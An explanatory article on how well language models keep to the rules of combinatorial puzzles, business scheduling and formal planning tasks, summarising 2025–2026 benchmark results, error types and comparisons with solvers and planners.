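# Do language models keep to the stated rules of combinatorial puzzles, and why broken rules go unnoticed

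## What does it mean for an answer to satisfy a puzzle's rules?

A combinatorial puzzle asks for an arrangement, such as a seating plan, a timetable or a delivery route, that keeps every rule on a list. Newspapers print small ones for amusement. Hospitals solve larger ones to draw up nurse rosters, universities to timetable exams, and logistics companies to decide which warehouses to open. People now give many such tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and describe the rules in everyday prose. The model usually replies with a complete plan and a short explanation of why it works, but the plan may still break a rule. An answer satisfies the puzzle only if it keeps every rule, so a timetable that puts one student in two exam halls at nine o'clock is wrong even if the rest of it is good.

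Computer scientists studied problems like these for decades before language models existed, and their terms define exactly what makes an answer wrong. *Constraint satisfaction problems* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint specifies which combinations of values are legal for some of the variables. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies all the constraints. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007) uses the example of a university's exam timetable, where the variables are the times and places of the exams. One constraint limits the number of students in a room to its capacity, and another requires two exams to be at different times if any student takes both.

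"Rule" is the everyday word for a constraint. An answer is feasible if it breaks no rules and infeasible if it breaks even one. Each broken rule counts as one violation. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on business planning problems, puts an answer with a single violation in the same class as one that breaks every rule. A model's feasibility rate is the share of puzzles for which its answer is feasible.

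### Five people in a row

Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Eva sit in a row of five seats, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. Each person is a variable, the possible values are the seat numbers, and there are five rules. In the right-hand column, each initial stands for that person's seat number.

| Rule | As a test on seat numbers |
|---|---|
| 1. Ana is not at an end | A is 2, 3 or 4 |
| 2. Ben is immediately left of Chloe | C = B + 1 |
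| 3. Dan is not next to Eva | D and E differ by more than 1 |
| 4. Eva is somewhere left of Ana | E is less than A |
| 5. Ana is next to Ben | A and B differ by exactly 1 |

A further rule, that no two people share a seat, may seem too obvious to state. But it reduces the number of ways to assign the seats from 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125, including one that puts all five people in seat 3, to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Realistic puzzles have many background rules of this kind. In *ZebraLogic*, a collection of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) point out that the clues also depend on unwritten facts of position, such as that nobody lives to the left of the leftmost house.

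Chloe sits directly to Ben's right (rule 2), so Ana, who must be next to Ben (rule 5), sits directly to his left. The three therefore sit together in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, and this block can start at seat 1, 2 or 3. Starting at seat 1 would put Ana at an end, which breaks rule 1. Starting at seat 3 would make Dan and Eva neighbours in seats 1 and 2, which breaks rule 3. So the block starts at seat 2. Eva must be to the left of Ana (rule 4), so she takes seat 1 and Dan takes seat 5. The only feasible order is Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan.

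No single rule is hard to satisfy, but satisfying them all together is. Of the 120 orders, 72 satisfy rule 1, 72 satisfy rule 3, and 24 satisfy rule 2, the strictest.

Here is an answer that does not manage it. It is an illustration, and no model wrote it:

> The correct seating is Eva, Ben, Chloe, Ana, Dan. Ben sits directly to the left of Chloe, and Ana is not at either end. Eva is to Ana's left, as required. Dan and Eva are at opposite ends, so they are not neighbours. This order satisfies every condition.

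The three sentences in the middle are true and cover rules 1 to 4. The explanation omits rule 5, which the order breaks because Ana is in seat 4 and Ben is in seat 2, with Chloe between them. The answer has one violation and is infeasible.

### Wishes, best answers and impossible demands

Whether that answer is wrong depends on how firmly the host meant rule 5. An answer must meet every hard constraint, but a soft constraint is a preference, and breaking it only worsens the answer's score. Rossi and colleagues describe a common way to handle preferences, which is to attach a penalty to each soft constraint and add up the penalties for those that an answer breaks.

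Suppose the host would merely like Ana to be next to Ben, and counts one penalty point if they sit apart. Rules 1 to 4 stay hard. Four orders are now feasible:

- Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan (no penalty)
- Eva, Ana, Dan, Ben, Chloe (one point)
- Eva, Ben, Chloe, Ana, Dan (one point)
- Ben, Chloe, Eva, Ana, Dan (one point)

The order at the top is optimal, meaning that it is feasible and no other feasible answer scores better. The order from the illustration is third on the list. The same seating was wrong before and is now second-best. Many practical problems mix both kinds of constraint, as Poole and Mackworth note, so anyone counting violations has to decide first which rules are hard.

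If all five rules are hard again and a sixth requires Dan to sit immediately left of Ana, the puzzle is unsatisfiable. The original rules allow only one order, and it puts Eva immediately left of Ana. There is also a more direct way to show this. Dan, Ana, Ben and Chloe would have to sit together in that order. Eva must be somewhere to the left of Ana, and the only free seat there is beside Dan, which breaks rule 3. The right reply to this version is that no solution exists, and any seating plan is a wrong answer.

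The direct argument does not depend on rule 1. Rules 2 to 6 cannot all be satisfied together, but any four of them can. Such a minimal conflicting set is called an irreducible infeasible subsystem, and it is useful to someone who has to decide which demand to give up. Gurobi, the commercial program that Tso and colleagues used to establish the right answers for their benchmark, can extract one from a problem that has no solution. Rossi and colleagues observe that people who list everything they want often find that no arrangement provides all of it, frequently because they wrote down wishes as requirements.

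### Checking an answer and finding one

Checking a proposed seating takes five tests, each on one or two seat numbers. A reader with a pencil can do it in under a minute, and a short program (a checker) can do it immediately. Finding a seating takes more work. The crudest method, generate-and-test, is to list every order and test each against the rules, which for five people means at most 120 orders.

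The gap between finding an answer and checking one widens quickly with size. Ten people can sit in about 3.6 million orders, fifteen in 1.3 trillion and twenty in 2.4 quintillion. A computer that tried a billion orders a second would need about four milliseconds for ten people, 22 minutes for fifteen and 77 years for twenty. The work of checking hardly grows, because thirty rules still need only thirty tests per answer. The puzzles of Lin and colleagues show the same pattern. With N houses and M attributes for each house (name, drink, hobby and so on), there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, where N! is the number of orders of N things. Four houses with three attributes allow 13,824 fillings, and six houses with six attributes allow about 140 million billion, but the average puzzle in the collection has only 10.4 clues to check.

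These counts describe the worst way to search, and good methods do far better. Backtracking seats one person at a time and applies each rule as soon as everyone it concerns has a seat. Putting Ana in seat 1 breaks rule 1, so the search can skip all 24 orders that begin with her. The derivation above was quicker still because it combined rules 2 and 5 into a block before trying any seats. A solver is a program that automates this kind of search and inference. Krupke writes in *The CP-SAT Primer*, a guide to one of Google's solvers, that such programs handle many theoretically hard problems reasonably well in practice. The number of possible arrangements is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, so Lin and colleagues also counted how many times a standard solver, Z3, ran into a contradiction and had to back up. Puzzles on which Z3 never has to back up can usually be solved by straightforward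 deduction.

No known method is fast on every puzzle, though. Constraint problems in general are NP-complete, so they belong to a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve reliably fast. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he believes it does not, but that solvers may still work well on the problems people care about.

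Finding an answer also does not necessarily take exponential time, meaning time that multiplies with each added variable. Many theorists assumed that it does for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in the same family, and called this assumption the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated proof, and a day later Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) did the same. This changes nothing for practical puzzles so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is in effect an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could hold. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the backtracking method that solvers such as Z3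 already use.

Five quick tests can show whether a given seating is feasible, but they can't show that no feasible seating exists or that a feasible plan is the cheapest possible. Confirming either claim requires searching all the possibilities or finding an argument that covers them, as the argument about Dan and Eva did for the six-rule version.

### Direct answers and answers from a solver

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The computation behind a token may already reflect what the model will write later, but the model cannot erase a token once it has written it. In the five-seat puzzle, an answer that opens with "Eva, Ben" will break a rule whatever names come next. Eva is on one side of Ben and Chloe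 has to follow him on the other, so Ana has no seat left beside him.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before its answer. In the working, the model can write "Eva, Ben", notice that Ana has nowhere to go, and try something else, which resembles backtracking. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models, early examples of the type, wrote nearly ten times as many tokens of hidden working as other models did, and wrote more of it on more complex puzzles. But a systematic search is guaranteed to find a solution if there is one and can show that there is none, whereas a model may miss cases or draw the wrong conclusion from the cases it does cover.

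A direct answer is one that a model produces itself, without running code or calling a solver, however long its working is. Alternatively, the model can translate the rules into formal statements, much like those in the right-hand column of the table above, pass them to a solver that searches for a solution, and report the result. Given the six-rule version, the solver Gurobi would return the status "infeasible", which means it has proved that no solution exists, according to Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*. The proof applies to the rules as the solver received them, so a mistake in translation can still make the answer wrong.

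In several older benchmarks, the model writes solver code, and the code's output is compared with a reference value. In *ConstraintBench*, the model gets a prose description of the problem and a format for the reply, and has one attempt, with no solver or feedback. Tso and colleagues think the older benchmarks test the ability to translate a problem into mathematics, while *ConstraintBench* tests the ability to reason through the constraints.

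## How often do current models break the rules of scheduling and allocation problems?

In February 2026, Tso and colleagues gave six leading models the same 200 business planning problems and checked every direct answer rule by rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro did best, following every rule on 130 problems (65.0%). Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worst, with 89 (44.5%). Of the 1,200 answers from all six models, 647 followed every rule, 531 broke at least one, and 22 were missing or unreadable.

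The 65.0% figure predates newer models, and part of the failure may be due to how the problems specified their answers.

### How the test works

The problems come from ten fields of operations research, the branch of applied mathematics for business and logistics decisions. In crew assignment, for instance, the model decides how many hours each worker spends on each task. In job-shop scheduling, it decides when each step of each job starts and on which machine. In facility location, it decides which sites to open and which customers each one serves.

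In one facility-location problem, a car company must choose which parts centres to open for its dealerships. The model receives the position and demand of each dealership, and the position, capacity and costs of each possible centre. Every dealership needs exactly one open centre within 50 distance units, and no centre may serve more demand than it has capacity for. One centre must stay open because of an existing contract, two others cannot both operate because of a union agreement, and opening a centre at one airport requires opening a second centre elsewhere. The task is to follow all these rules at the lowest total cost.

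A language model wrote each scenario from a random combination of industry, company size, urgency, region and specialisation, and could use the solver Gurobi to check whether its draft had a feasible answer. If the draft had none, Gurobi returned a set of conflicting rules and the model tried again, up to nine times. Tso and colleagues kept a problem only if Gurobi then found an answer and proved it optimal, so every problem in the test has a solution and the tested models never had to recognise an impossible one.

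The checker first checks for basic faults in the reply, such as unknown names, negative quantities and missing entries, and then tests each rule. It also calculates the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, usually cost, profit or time) from the decisions themselves. A feasible answer counts as optimal if its objective is within 0.1% of Gurobi's.

The models had plenty of room to reason, since each could write up to 64,000 tokens. The OpenAI and Anthropic models could use 55,000 of those for reasoning, and the OpenAI models ran at high reasoning effort. Gemini ran at its default reasoning setting, which may explain some of its deficit.

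### Results by model

| Model | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Missing or unreadable answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 5 |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% | 0 |

The two GPT-5.2 models are clearly ahead of the rest on feasibility, but the ranking within each group is unreliable. GPT-5.2-pro beat GPT-5.2 by two problems out of 200. With a test of that size, a 65% rate could shift by about seven points either way depending on which problems happened to be included.

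Claude Opus 4.6's rank also depends on how one counts missing answers, which the benchmark treats as infeasible. In 18 of the 22 cases across all models, the model used all its tokens on working and never gave an answer. Leaving these cases out puts Opus 4.6 at 52.4%, slightly above Opus 4.5 at 51.8%. Counting them as failures seems right for someone who needs a plan, but it is less suitable for measuring how often models break rules.

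Tso and colleagues ran each problem once, at a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. When they reran 20 of the problems, they got identical answers. The test therefore does not show how much the results would vary at ordinary settings, where the same model may produce a feasible plan on one attempt and an infeasible one on the next.

### Results by field

Rates varied far more by field than by model. The best model's overall rate was about 20 points above the worst model's, while rates by field ranged from 0.8% to 85.0%.

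| Field | Feasible (average of six models) | Lowest and highest model | Feasible and optimal (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 65–100% | 0.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 65–95% | 56.7% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 70–90% | 10.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 60–95% | 34.2% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 55–85% | 42.5% |
| Investment portfolios | 66.7% | 65–70% | 10.0% |
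| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 10–80% | 0.0% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 5–70% | 14.2% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 0–25% | 2.5% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0–5% | 0.0% |

Tso and colleagues relate the spread to how strongly the rules interact. In production mix, where the model decides how many units of each product to make, the rules are fairly independent, so changing the plan to satisfy one rule often doesn't affect the others. In crew assignment, every task needs enough hours, workloads must stay balanced, and workers need the right qualifications. Giving a qualified worker more hours on one task may unbalance the workloads, and moving those hours to someone else may leave another task short.

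This account is plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it, because the fields differ in many other ways and nobody adjusted them to be equally hard.

The ranking of models also changes from field to field. On vehicle routing, the three OpenAI models produced feasible answers to between 65% and 80% of the problems, while the two Claude models and Gemini each did so for 10%. The small model o4-mini had the best rate on order fulfilment and the worst on shift scheduling. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each field has only 20 problems, and an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 85%. The gap on vehicle routing is much too large to be explained by chance. A model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it handles a particular kind of planning.

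The test is this small because it was expensive to run. A single answer cost between $0.50 and $3.00, depending on the model.

### Feasible plans and best plans

When the models kept every rule, their plans were usually good, averaging between 89.0% (o4-mini) and 96.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the best possible objective value. Tso and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding a plan that keeps the rules, rather than finding the best such plan.

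Whether feasibility is a greater obstacle than optimality depends on how good a plan has to be. Models failed to keep the rules on 46% of problems. Under the 0.1% standard, only 205 of the 647 feasible answers were optimal, a 68% miss rate, so optimality is the greater obstacle. If a plan within 5% of the best is good enough, 457 of the 647 pass, and feasibility becomes the greater obstacle. This is the case for the many businesses that would probably accept a plan costing 5% too much but may be unable to use one that breaks a contract or overloads a warehouse.

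The high averages are also less impressive than they look. Tso and colleagues point out that simple methods often get within 5 or 10% of the best answer once they have found a feasible one, and that the last few per cent are the difficult part.

Facility location had the highest feasibility rate of the ten fields, and GPT-5.2-pro kept every rule on all 20 problems. Yet none of the 102 feasible answers from the six models was optimal. The closest cost 0.80% more than the best plan, and the median cost 9.41% more. The authors suspect that the models relied on rules of thumb, such as opening cheap sites and sending customers to the nearest one. Such methods tend to produce feasible plans, but finding the cheapest plan requires weighing the fixed cost of each site against its running costs and spare capacity. In shift scheduling, by contrast, more than half of the feasible answers were optimal.

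### What went wrong in the infeasible answers

The checker recorded 4,314 violations. Tso and colleagues sorted all but 145 of them into four classes, which largely follow the fields.

- **Misunderstood structure (2,758 violations, in project planning and crew assignment).** In project planning, the typical error was a duration cut short, where the model scheduled a task for fewer periods than it needed. In crew assignment, many tasks received too few hours.
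- **Invented names (691, in bin packing).** Models put items into bins that do not exist. One answer used a bin called "b2-1", which was not among the bins in the problem.
- **Missed rules (615, in vehicle routing, investment portfolios and shift scheduling).** Models built otherwise valid delivery routes that ignored the times at which customers could receive goods. Some portfolios left out a required share of defensive assets, and some rosters broke the rules on rest between shifts.
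- **Exceeded limits (105, in facility location and order fulfilment).** Models opened slightly too many sites and went over budget, often by a small margin.

Counting violations makes the first class look more common than it is, because one misunderstanding can break a rule for every task in a project. The 110 failed project plans contain about 13 violations each, while the 25 failures in order fulfilment contain about one each. Project planning and crew assignment account for 64% of the violations but 41% of the failed answers. The fields with missed rules account for 14% of the violations and 26% of the failed answers.

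Those missed rules deserve more attention than their share of the violations suggests, because they are harder to notice. Anyone who knows the work is likely to see that a plan full of impossible durations is wrong, but a delivery route that visits every customer looks good even when it reaches one of them an hour too late.

### Did the models misread the question?

The near-zero rates in project planning and crew assignment could be due to unclear instructions rather than weak reasoning. All six models, which came from three companies, cut durations short on nearly all of the project-planning problems. Tso and colleagues interpret this as a systematic failure to understand how durations work in this field, but a mistake this consistent across companies could also come from the wording of the instructions.

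For example, suppose a three-week task starts in week 1. Someone who counts the last week as a working week would write that it finishes in week 3. A checker that subtracts the start from the finish would get two weeks and mark the task as too short. This particular mismatch is a guess, but one like it would produce the same error on task after task, even in sensible schedules.

The invented bins may have a similar origin, since "b2-1" could be a model's own label for the first bin of type b2. The paper describes the invented names as errors of output structure, not of reasoning about the rules.

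Some evidence suggests that unclear instructions don't explain all the errors. GPT-5.2-pro answered 70% of the bin-packing problems correctly, so the format was usable. GPT-5.2 produced five feasible project plans out of 20. The violations in crew assignment were of 38 different types, which a single unclear convention would not easily produce. Adding a worked example to each prompt and checking whether the errors disappear could separate the two explanations.

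Leaving out both near-zero fields gives a rough idea of how much they affect the results. On this more generous count, the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, would have feasible answers to 129 of 160 problems (80.6%), and Gemini to 89 (55.6%).

### Wrong totals

The models also had to report the objective value of their own plans. Tso and colleagues compared these values with the checker's and found that they differed in 150 of the 1,200 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest mismatches, with 20 in 200 problems, and Gemini had the most, with 34. The other four models each had between 22 and 26.

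Many of the errors were large. When a model's figure was wrong, the median error was 13.7% for GPT-5.2-pro, 3.8% for o4-mini and 20.9% for Gemini. On one problem, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported an objective 2.3 times the true value. Gemini's worst errors came from investment problems, including one where it reported a return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057. The paper attributes this to writing percentages in place of decimals, but that alone would have given 10.57, so there must have been a further error.

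A wrong total does not make a plan infeasible, and these errors did not affect the scores above because the checker did not use the models' own figures. They do matter when someone asks for several plans and picks the one with the lowest stated total, or when a model in an automated system uses its own estimate to decide whether a plan is good enough. In both cases, a program should recalculate the total from the plan.

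### Other tests and newer models

Models also failed often in other tests from 2026, though the rates are not directly comparable because the problems differ. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports a feasibility rate of 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an average of 15.2% for 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy ranging from 18.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 66.9% for GPT-5.5 on 329 combinatorial puzzles.

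A later study, *ASTOR* (October 2026), which is about turning written problems into formal ones, again shows large differences between kinds of problem. Its baseline of direct answers satisfied an average of 99.0% of the hard constraints in a set of travel-planning problems, but only 31.8% in nurse rostering and 5.3% in a third set, LexiBench. At least some of the nurse-rostering runs used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These percentages are average shares of constraints satisfied, so they can't be compared with the 65.0%, which is a feasibility rate.

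Studies of the newest models often give them tools, which changes what the results measure. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) used several Claude models released between June and September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models ran inside Claude Code, which lets a model write programs, run them, read the output and try again until its time runs out. An independent checker verified every schedule. Because the models' programs produced the schedules, the results don't show how often the models break the rules when they write a schedule directly.

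The 65.0% is best read as a measurement of direct answers from one model in early 2026, and it is a poor guide to what a late-2026 model can do with code. Tso and colleagues do not recommend direct answers for real operations anyway, but they see a use for them where no solver is available, where an answer is needed quickly, or where a solver can start from the model's plan and improve it.

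## How far have reasoning models closed the gap on logic grids and formal planning?

Researchers long used planning tasks and logic grids to show that language models cannot keep to rules over many steps. Reasoning models have closed much of that gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program in the same study. On a standard set of logic grids, the top score for direct answers was 91.7% in June 2026, although models still fail on many harder and larger grids.

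### What makes a plan valid

A planning task consists of a start state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid only if every action's preconditions are true just before that action and the goal is met after the last one.

Suppose a truck is in Stockholm, a parcel is in Oslo, and the goal is to have the parcel in London. The truck can drive from whichever city it is in to any other. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city, and unloading requires the parcel to be in the truck. This plan is valid:

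1. Drive from Stockholm to Oslo.
2. Load the parcel in Oslo.
3. Drive from Oslo to London.
4. Unload the parcel in London.

Without step 1, the plan fails at its first action, because the truck is in Stockholm and cannot load anything in Oslo. The plan still reads well and seems to end with the parcel in London.

The rules of a seating puzzle apply to the finished arrangement, but whether an action in a plan is legal depends on the actions before it, so a checker has to keep track of the state. The International Planning Competition uses a program called VAL to do this. VAL begins with the start state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal.

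VAL needs a task in exact form. Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files. The domain file defines the actions, and the task file lists the objects, the start state and the goal. A planner is a program that searches for plans, and it plays the same role here as a solver does for seating or scheduling.

### From PlanBench to the 2025 models

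PlanBench, a test from 2022, was for several years the main evidence that language models could not plan. Its best-known part has 600 tasks from Blocksworld, where the model must stack blocks in a given order. According to The Decoder, the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. Conventional models failed almost completely on "Mystery Blocksworld", which disguises the same tasks with different words, and this suggested that they relied on similar text about blocks they had seen before. OpenAI's o1 then solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

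Models without long reasoning still did badly on tasks written in PDDL. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) covers 20 models of the GPT-4o generation. Most could write task files with correct syntax, but they struggled to produce plans.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 45 tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's range of sizes. Because the tasks were new, they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some are very large, with up to 477 blocks to stack or 470 lift passengers to deliver. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common pitfalls. A task counted as solved only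 if VAL accepted the plan.

The researchers also made a second version of every task by replacing the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. This doesn't affect a planner, which treats names as labels, but it removes the hints that words such as "truck" and "load" give a language model.

| Model or planner | Solved, original names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
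|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (an older planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5, from the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, solved none of the tasks with their original names.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is too small to show that it plans better, especially with only one attempt per task. The comparison also depends on computing resources. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and up to 30 minutes per task, while Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory. Still, a general-purpose model that performs about as well as specialised software on tasks of this size is a large change from the PlanBench results. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps,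 and a single illegal action would have invalidated any of them.

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. So GPT-5 still depends heavily on meaningful names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro much less. Some of this robustness may come from longer reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the earlier model, used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks than on the originals.

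### Results by domain

The totals for GPT-5 and LAMA are almost identical, but the two did well in different places. Each figure below is out of 45.

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
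| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks one at a time | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall because of Spanner and Childsnack, where it solved 83 of 90 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains together, GPT-5 solved 122 of 270 tasks and LAMA solved 171. Spanner can be solved with a simple routine of picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. A model that finds this routine can apply it to hundreds of spanners, whereas LAMA searches for each plan without such a routine. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, so the order of moves matters and no simple routine is enough.

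Random names had a small overall effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but caused larger changes in individual domains. Its score fell from 38 to 25 in Childsnack and from 23 to 9 in Miconic, but rose from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld and from 30 to 39 in Spanner. Random names should not make a task easier, so the gains are probably due to chance or the longer reasoning.

### What happened in the unsolved tasks?

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved and GPT-5 left 155. The type of failure matters to anyone who relies on a model's plan, because they may never notice an illegal action in, say, step 212, while a missing answer or a statement that the model could not find a plan is only inconvenient.

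The study does not separate these cases. It counts every task without a VAL-approved plan as unsolved, so the number of invalid plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro could be anywhere from 0 to 115.

Some details of the set-up suggest that invalid plans were common. The prompt included an instruction to provide only the plan, and its checklist did not cover what to do if the model found none. GPT-5 answered every task within 30 minutes, so none of its failures was a time-out. DeepSeek R1 took longer than that on a handful of the renamed tasks, and all of those answers were wrong. But some plans may have been cut off at the model's output limit, and VAL would reject those too.

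The classical planner LAMA is sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid, so it returned no plan for the 156 tasks it failed to solve. Language models can return invalid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues run VAL on every answer and discard the plans that fail. Anyone who does the same can treat Gemini 3.1 Pro as a planner that returns either a valid plan or nothing. Its invalid plans may otherwise look as convincing as its valid ones.

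*ACPBench Hard*, which tests the separate skills that planning requires, reports weaker results. With few exceptions, the models it tested, including reasoning models, scored below 65% on its tasks. They did badly even at identifying which actions are possible in a given state. This seems hard to reconcile with valid plans of 500 steps, though the two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the conflict. The tasks also differ. A planner needs only one useful legal action at each step, so a model could write valid plans in a domain it handles well and still do badly at identifying every action the rules permit.

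### Logic grids

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver has to work out which attributes belong together from a list of clues. Lin and colleagues give an example with three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, each with a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
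- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and is not in the second house, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in the third. This puts the cook in the second house. Arnold is not in the first house, so he is the cook and drinks water. That leaves Peter in the first house with tea. The photographer is not in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

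This puzzle has only (3!)^3 = 216 possible fillings. The 1,000 puzzles in *ZebraLogic* range from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. To make each puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as only one solution remains. A model gets credit only if every cell of its grid is right. Because the solution is unique, any complete grid that differs from it breaks at least one rule.

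In early 2025, conventional models solved few puzzles beyond the small grids. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, solved 36.2% of all puzzles and 1.0% of those in the largest size class, where each grid can be filled in more than ten billion ways. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 78.7% overall and 28.5% of the largest. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% and 42.5%, but its scores are the best of three runs, while the other models had one run each.

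These scores are out of date, and the public leaderboard is not much more current. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's top entry in June 2026 was 91.7%, for o3-mini at high reasoning effort, a model from January 2025. This is more likely because nobody had submitted newer models than because newer models do worse.

A harder set is a better test of more recent models. In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 500 grids of roughly the same sizes as the originals but with more difficult clues. The solver Z3 ran into about twice as many contradictions on them, averaging 59.4 per puzzle against 28.9 for the original set. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode solved 73.2% of the new grids. It still failed on about two in five of the largest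 ones, but its 58.4% there is well above o1's 42.5% on easier puzzles of similar size.

Oddly, the same model did worse on small grids (76.8% solved) than on medium ones (84.8%). A small grid can be filled in fewer than 1,000 ways, so the length of the search is unlikely to explain the errors. The model may have interpreted some types of clue, such as "far left", differently from the program that generated the puzzles. If so, some of the errors on larger grids have the same cause, and 73.2% understates how well the model reasons.

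### Grids with up to eight houses

Skaisgiris and colleagues also extended the range of grid sizes with *ZebraExtreme*, a set of 400 puzzles that run from seven houses with five attributes to eight houses with ten. The smallest grids can be filled in about 3 × 10^18 ways and the largest in about 10^46. Models that answered directly almost always failed. The best, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, solved five of the 400 puzzles (1.25%).

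This result covers only open models of up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, with output capped at about 30,000 tokens, so it does not show that large grids defeat current reasoning models in general. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached the token limit on all 400 puzzles before giving an answer, so its score of zero reflects missing answers rather than broken rules. It did far better when it translated the clues for a solver, so it could evidently interpret most of the puzzles. It is still unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on these grids with a generous token limit.

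The effect of a low cap is also visible on the original *ZebraLogic* puzzles. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B solved 35.5%, half as many as the version without long reasoning (70.9%). Skaisgiris and colleagues suspect that extended reasoning leads the model to focus on irrelevant details, but a simpler explanation is that it ran out of tokens. Lin and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview used an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens on these puzzles, which is above that limit.

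### Why models can succeed here and fail at scheduling

GPT-5.2-pro, the best model in *ConstraintBench*, broke a rule or gave no usable answer on 35% of the business problems. A model that matches the best planners may still break the rules of a staff roster.

Part of the contrast comes from judging the models against different baselines. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the planning tasks, which is close to GPT-5.2-pro's 65.0% feasibility rate on *ConstraintBench*. The 68% looks like a success because the best planner also failed on a third of the tasks. On *ConstraintBench*, the solver Gurobi had found the best answer to every problem, so 65.0% looks like a failure. The two results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from these percentages which test is harder for a language model.

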